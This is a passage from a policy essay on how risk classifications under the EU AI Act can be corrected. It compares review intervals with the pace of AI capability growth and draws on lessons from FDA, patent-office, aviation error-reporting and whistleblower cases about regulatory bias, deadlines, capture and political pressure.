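Outsiders will find it hard to trigger such a case. *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), written by the law firm CMS and promoted by Microsoft, explains that under the simplified registration, providers who use the Article 6(3) filter no longer have to publish their reasoning. The public entry will show which condition the provider relies on. Authorities can request the full assessment, but a journalist or a rejected applicant cannot.

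The Commission can correct the classification of a whole category by adding, modifying or removing a listed use under Article 7, without a new law. The European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the list, sets out the conditions. The Commission may add a use that falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. To remove a use, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. Read literally, the second condition would block most removals, since almost any safety duty gives someone a little protection.

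Parliament and Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. It is unclear when the Commission can first use the power. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for Annex III systems, but Article 97 conferred the power for five years from August 2024.

Classifying a use outside the eight areas as high-risk requires a new law. This could matter for chatbots that offer emotional support, which one member state suggested classifying as high-risk. The Commission found that most of these chatbots fit none of the listed uses and decided to monitor them.

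General-purpose models have their own procedure. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the criteria for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The provider can contest the classification. The Commission can also designate a model itself, and under Article 90 of the *EU AI Act* a panel of independent scientists can prompt it to do so with a "qualified alert". After six months, a provider with new evidence can request a reassessment.

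The capability standard rises as the best models improve, so a provider could argue that its two-year-old model no longer belongs in the class, even though the model is as capable of harm as when it was designated. The Commission should consider whether defenses have improved since then, as well as whether newer models have surpassed it.

### Where information can stall

Suppose several people over fifty complain to a national equality body after ranking tools reject them. Under the amended Article 77, the body must request the providers' files through the market surveillance authority, which must act "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline. If a tool runs on its provider's own general-purpose model, the AI Office is usually in charge. The national authority then has to send it a reasoned request, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will act. If the complaints suggest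 that the list of uses is wrong, someone still has to tell the officials who prepare the Commission's yearly review.

*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025) lists the ways officials can revise the Act and its supporting rules, such as amending Annex III or writing standards, and marks which kinds of enforcement work should inform each. According to the paper, almost every kind of enforcement work should inform almost every type of revision.

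The routes for this information are much less clear. When a sector regulator, such as one for medical devices, finds a problem, either its EU-wide coordination group or the national AI authority might take it to the AI Office. Lewis and colleagues found that the Act does not settle which. In Ireland, ten agencies and departments shared market surveillance under the product laws connected to the Act, and nine more bodies protected fundamental rights. People harmed by a system have little formal role beyond complaining, asking for an explanation of a decision and using whistleblower protection.

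Keeping the same case number for a complaint as it moves between offices would help. Each office would record when it received the case and who has it now, and the last office would tell the first what happened. Otherwise, the equality body may assume that the AI Office is investigating while the AI Office waits for a properly reasoned request.

### Review intervals and the pace of AI

Regular reviews are meant to catch errors that nobody reports. The Act's review intervals are short for a law but long compared with the pace of AI progress. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks,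 which is about a tenfold increase per year.

| Interval in the Act | Length | Growth in task length at this pace |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament and Council may object to a change in the list | 3 to 6 months | 1.8 to 3.2 times |
| AI Office answers a national authority's request | Up to 4 months | 2.2 times |
| Provider may ask for its model's status to be reassessed | After 6 months | 3.2 times |
| Commission reviews the listed uses and the bans | 1 year | 10 times |
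| Commission reviews the eight areas | 4 years | About 10,000 times |

The last figure is unreliable because few trends hold for four years. A tool that ranks job applicants also doesn't become ten times as dangerous because models can write longer programs. The comparison matters most for general-purpose models and for products that act on their own, where a judgment of what the system can do may be out of date within months. For those, the authority could reopen the file whenever a provider replaces the underlying model, which would work better than reviewing it on a set date.

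The European Commission's *Article 112*, the official text of the review duty, says the four-yearly reports must look closely at the authorities' resources, the fines they impose, technical standards, and the number of companies entering the market. The list does not include how many classifications turned out to be wrong.

### What the first EU review found

The Commission completed its first yearly review on 20 May 2026, more than 21 months after the Act entered into force. The review used 3,791 incidents collected in an OECD database, mostly from news coverage, between January 2024 and May 2025. The newest incident was almost a year old by the time the review was completed.

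Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. The Commission looked more closely at about 30% of the incidents, and about a third of those, or some 380, appeared to belong to the Annex III areas. A "considerable number" of these were not clearly covered by any listed use, so lawmakers may have under-classified the uses involved. Many involved political disinformation. The Commission did not change Annex III but marked several uses for monitoring, including debt collection and AI companions.

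The Commission gave no exact shares because the database entries were too brief to classify reliably. It could have investigated a random sample of 300 incidents, which would have given the Annex III share to within about four percentage points.

The method could hardly have revealed over-classification, because a database of harm cannot show that a listed use is harmless. The Commission also held a consultation, which drew 547 responses. The Commission reported that most respondents did not support removing any use and that around 20% wanted additions or extensions, but it counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list.

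Many member states thought any change premature because the high-risk rules do not yet apply, which is a fair reason to leave the list alone this time. But the review found one clear gap in the bans, which covered neither nudification apps nor AI that produces child abuse material. Parliament and Council banned both seven weeks later. They could act that quickly because an amending law had been before them since November 2025, and the next gap may have to wait for a new law.

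### What scheduled look-backs have changed

The United States has required agencies to review some of their existing rules since 1980, and the results depend on who picks the rules. The GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) covered more than 1,300 reviews by nine agencies between 2001 and 2006. The agencies said that reviews they chose to do led to action more often than reviews required by law. In a 2014 report on a later program, in which 22 agencies drew up their own plans, the GAO found that more than 90% of completed reviews led to a change in the text of a rule.

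Agencies probably listed rules they already wanted to change, often to update a form or clarify a paragraph, so the high rate does not show that nine out of ten rules were faulty. A required review covers rules that the agency would rather leave alone, but the agency can satisfy the requirement by concluding that they need no changes.

Agencies are poor judges of their own rules, partly because the staff who know a rule best often wrote it. Companies that have already paid to comply may also defend a rule that keeps new competitors out. The economist Michael Greenstone argued in 2009 that agencies evaluate rules mainly before they take effect, when the least is known about them, and that an independent body should assess the results afterward.

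A schedule works better when someone can enforce it. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and left it unchanged until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90%. It acted then because an environmental group had sued and a court had set a deadline. An AI law could likewise let providers and affected people sue over an overdue review, but not over its conclusion.

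### Why corrections tend to run one way

Officials get more blame for harm that people can see than for a useful product that never arrived. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, complained in 1974 that he could not find a single case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticizing its approvals were too frequent to count.

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA is cautious because its authority depends on its reputation among doctors, scientists, companies and Congress. It earned much of that reputation by keeping thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries, off the American market. Withdrawing a drug shows that the agency made a mistake, which damages its reputation in a way that delaying a drug usually does not.

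The pressure can reverse when the people harmed by delay are organized. In a 2002 study, *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval*, Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster for diseases with wealthier patient organizations and more press coverage. AIDS activists, who protested outside the FDA in 1988, are the best-known example of such a group.

Patients whose hospital never gets an AI tool for reading scans will rarely know what they missed, so they are unlikely to organize. Pressure to move systems to a lower risk class will come mostly from their providers.

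Three practices would make it less risky for an official to approve a move to a lower risk tier. A panel can make the decision instead of one person. The file can record whether the tier changed because of new evidence, an unclear rule or a reviewer's mistake, so that not every correction looks like an admission of fault. The authority can also publish yearly estimates of how many systems it missed and how many it over-classified, side by side. A minister who sees "15 missed, 155 over-classified" will at least have to explain a decision to work on only one kind of error.

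### Decisions made just before a deadline

Deadlines shorten the wait but can lower the quality of decisions. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and the agency has had target dates for its reviews. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before the target date with drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in those two months. The estimate is rough (95% interval 1.3 to 27.8) because withdrawals are rare.

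FDA staff disputed some of the data. In a second analysis in 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter and colleagues again found that approvals cluster just before the deadline and that the drugs approved then later have more safety problems. Reviewers may need until the deadline to assess difficult drugs, so the pattern does not prove that haste caused the harm. But FDA advisory committee records suggested that deadlines reduced late discussion, when doubts about hard cases tend to surface.

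Patent examiners provide a cleaner comparison because the US patent office gives them less time per application as they are promoted. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) found that after promotion, the same examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, including weaker ones.

An AI authority should still set enforceable deadlines, as the FDA's device classes show. To limit the harm from rushed decisions, it can publish how many are made in the last two weeks before a deadline and have other reviewers recheck a random sample of them. If these decisions turn out to be worse than earlier ones, the authority needs more staff or a longer period, and it can use the figures to request either.

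### Staff who report errors

The first person to know about a classification error is often the one who made it or a close colleague. A plane crash showed the aviation industry why such people need a safe way to report errors. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

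The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots had little reason to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names and identifying details before anyone else sees a report. The FAA does not use the reports for punishment, and it waives the penalty for an unintended violation if the pilot filed a report within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports.

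The FAA later created a similar program for its own air traffic controllers, whose jobs are more like those of an AI authority's staff. A committee that includes managers and union representatives reviews each report and decides on a fix. In 2012, the Transportation Department's inspector general warned that without better oversight, people might see the program as an amnesty that accepted every report, whether or not it qualified.

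Removing names from error reports won't protect anyone in a small authority, where a description of the file reveals who handled it. National authorities in the EU could share one reporting office, separate from all of them, so that a report about a hiring tool might have come from any of 27 countries.

A reviewer who hears an account of a mistake should not be able to pass it to the personnel department. Managers could still discipline someone for bribery or for hiding evidence, but they would have to prove it with evidence from other sources. Some careless people will escape punishment under this rule, but the authority will learn about errors that would otherwise stay hidden.

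Staff who go outside the organization take larger risks. In 2010, the FDA began secretly monitoring the computers of some scientists in its device center. They had complained, including to Congress, that managers were overriding their objections to imaging devices. The agency said it was looking for leaks of companies' confidential data. In 2014, the health department's inspector general found that concern reasonable, but said managers should first have considered whether such intrusive monitoring was appropriate.

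Whistleblower laws often protect only people who report a breach of the law. In 2012, Carmen Segarra, an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, concluded that Goldman Sachs lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. By Segarra's account, managers pressed her to soften the finding, and she was fired after she refused. The Reserve Bank denied that her refusal led to the firing. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014, partly because the guidance that Goldman had allegedly failed to follow was neither a law nor a regulation.

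The AI Act has the same gap. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report infringements of the Act. But a reviewer who says that a lawful classification misjudges the risk is not reporting an infringement, so an authority's own staff rules should protect anyone who reports in good faith that a tier is wrong. Outsiders need protection too. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (November 2026) asked the Commission to strengthen safeguards for third parties who give it information.

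Managers should expect more error reports when these protections work. In a 1996 study of hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that better-led teams recorded more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. An authority that ranks its offices by how few mistakes they report will reward offices that don't report their mistakes.

### Capture and political pressure

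The people who decide on corrections can be biased by the hope of a job in industry. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient toward other firms that might have hired them.

The prospect of an industry job does not always make officials lenient. In a 2015 study of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues found that those who later joined law firms defending clients against the agency had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because tough enforcement let them demonstrate their skill. Reviewers who classify AI systems have fewer chances to demonstrate skill publicly, so the evidence from the patent office probably applies to them better.

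A long ban on industry jobs would drive away the few people who understand both the models and the rules. The authority could instead require staff to report job talks with a provider at once, and take those staff off that company's files. It can also recheck a sample of past decisions by anyone who leaves for a provider.

Independent reviewers also need protection from politicians. The head of the GAO serves a single 15-year term, so has little to gain from pleasing a president or a party, and can be removed only by Congress. The dispute over who hired the reviewers of Silicon Valley Bank's supervision would have been milder if someone with that kind of job security had chosen them.

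A fixed term alone is weak protection for officials who report errors. In August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak hiring for July and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by 258,000 jobs. Such revisions are routine, but President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, alleging without evidence that the figures were rigged. She was in the second year of a four-year term. That January, Trump had also dismissed about 17 inspectors general without the 30 days' notice to Congress that the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

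An AI authority that publishes its own errors will give its opponents evidence to use against it. A government that wants lighter rules can cite the 155 over-classified systems, and one that wants a scapegoat can cite the 15 missed ones. A minister can also order a review of only one tier, which would find only one kind of error. The law could require every review to sample both tiers, on terms that the authority publishes before the review starts. It could also allow reviewers to be removed only for misconduct, and only by a vote of parliament.

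### A list of what remains to be done

A review that ends in a report may change nothing. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations and relies on tracking them publicly. The Transportation Department must reply within 90 days with either a timetable or its reasons for refusing. The board then labels each recommendation as open or closed and the response as acceptable or unacceptable, so a refusal stays on the record.

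An AI authority could keep a similar list, with a named person responsible for each item.

| Finding | Change | Owner | Due | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept that ranking tools are "preparatory" without reading the logs | Require three months of customer logs | Head of classification | March 2027 | Reviewers catch more of the planted ranking tools |
| Simple sorting tools are in the high tier because they relate to admissions | Move them down and tell their providers | Deputy director | June 2027 | No rise in upheld complaints after a year |
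| Providers change scoring models without telling anyone | Require notice within 14 days | Chief lawyer | September 2027 | Random checks find no unreported changes |

An agency can carry out a recommendation without solving the problem, as GAO's second test of radioactive materials licensing showed, so the authority should close an item only when the evidence in the last column exists. If an item is six months overdue, its owner should have to explain the delay in public to a parliamentary committee, which can then press for the staff or legal change the owner needs.
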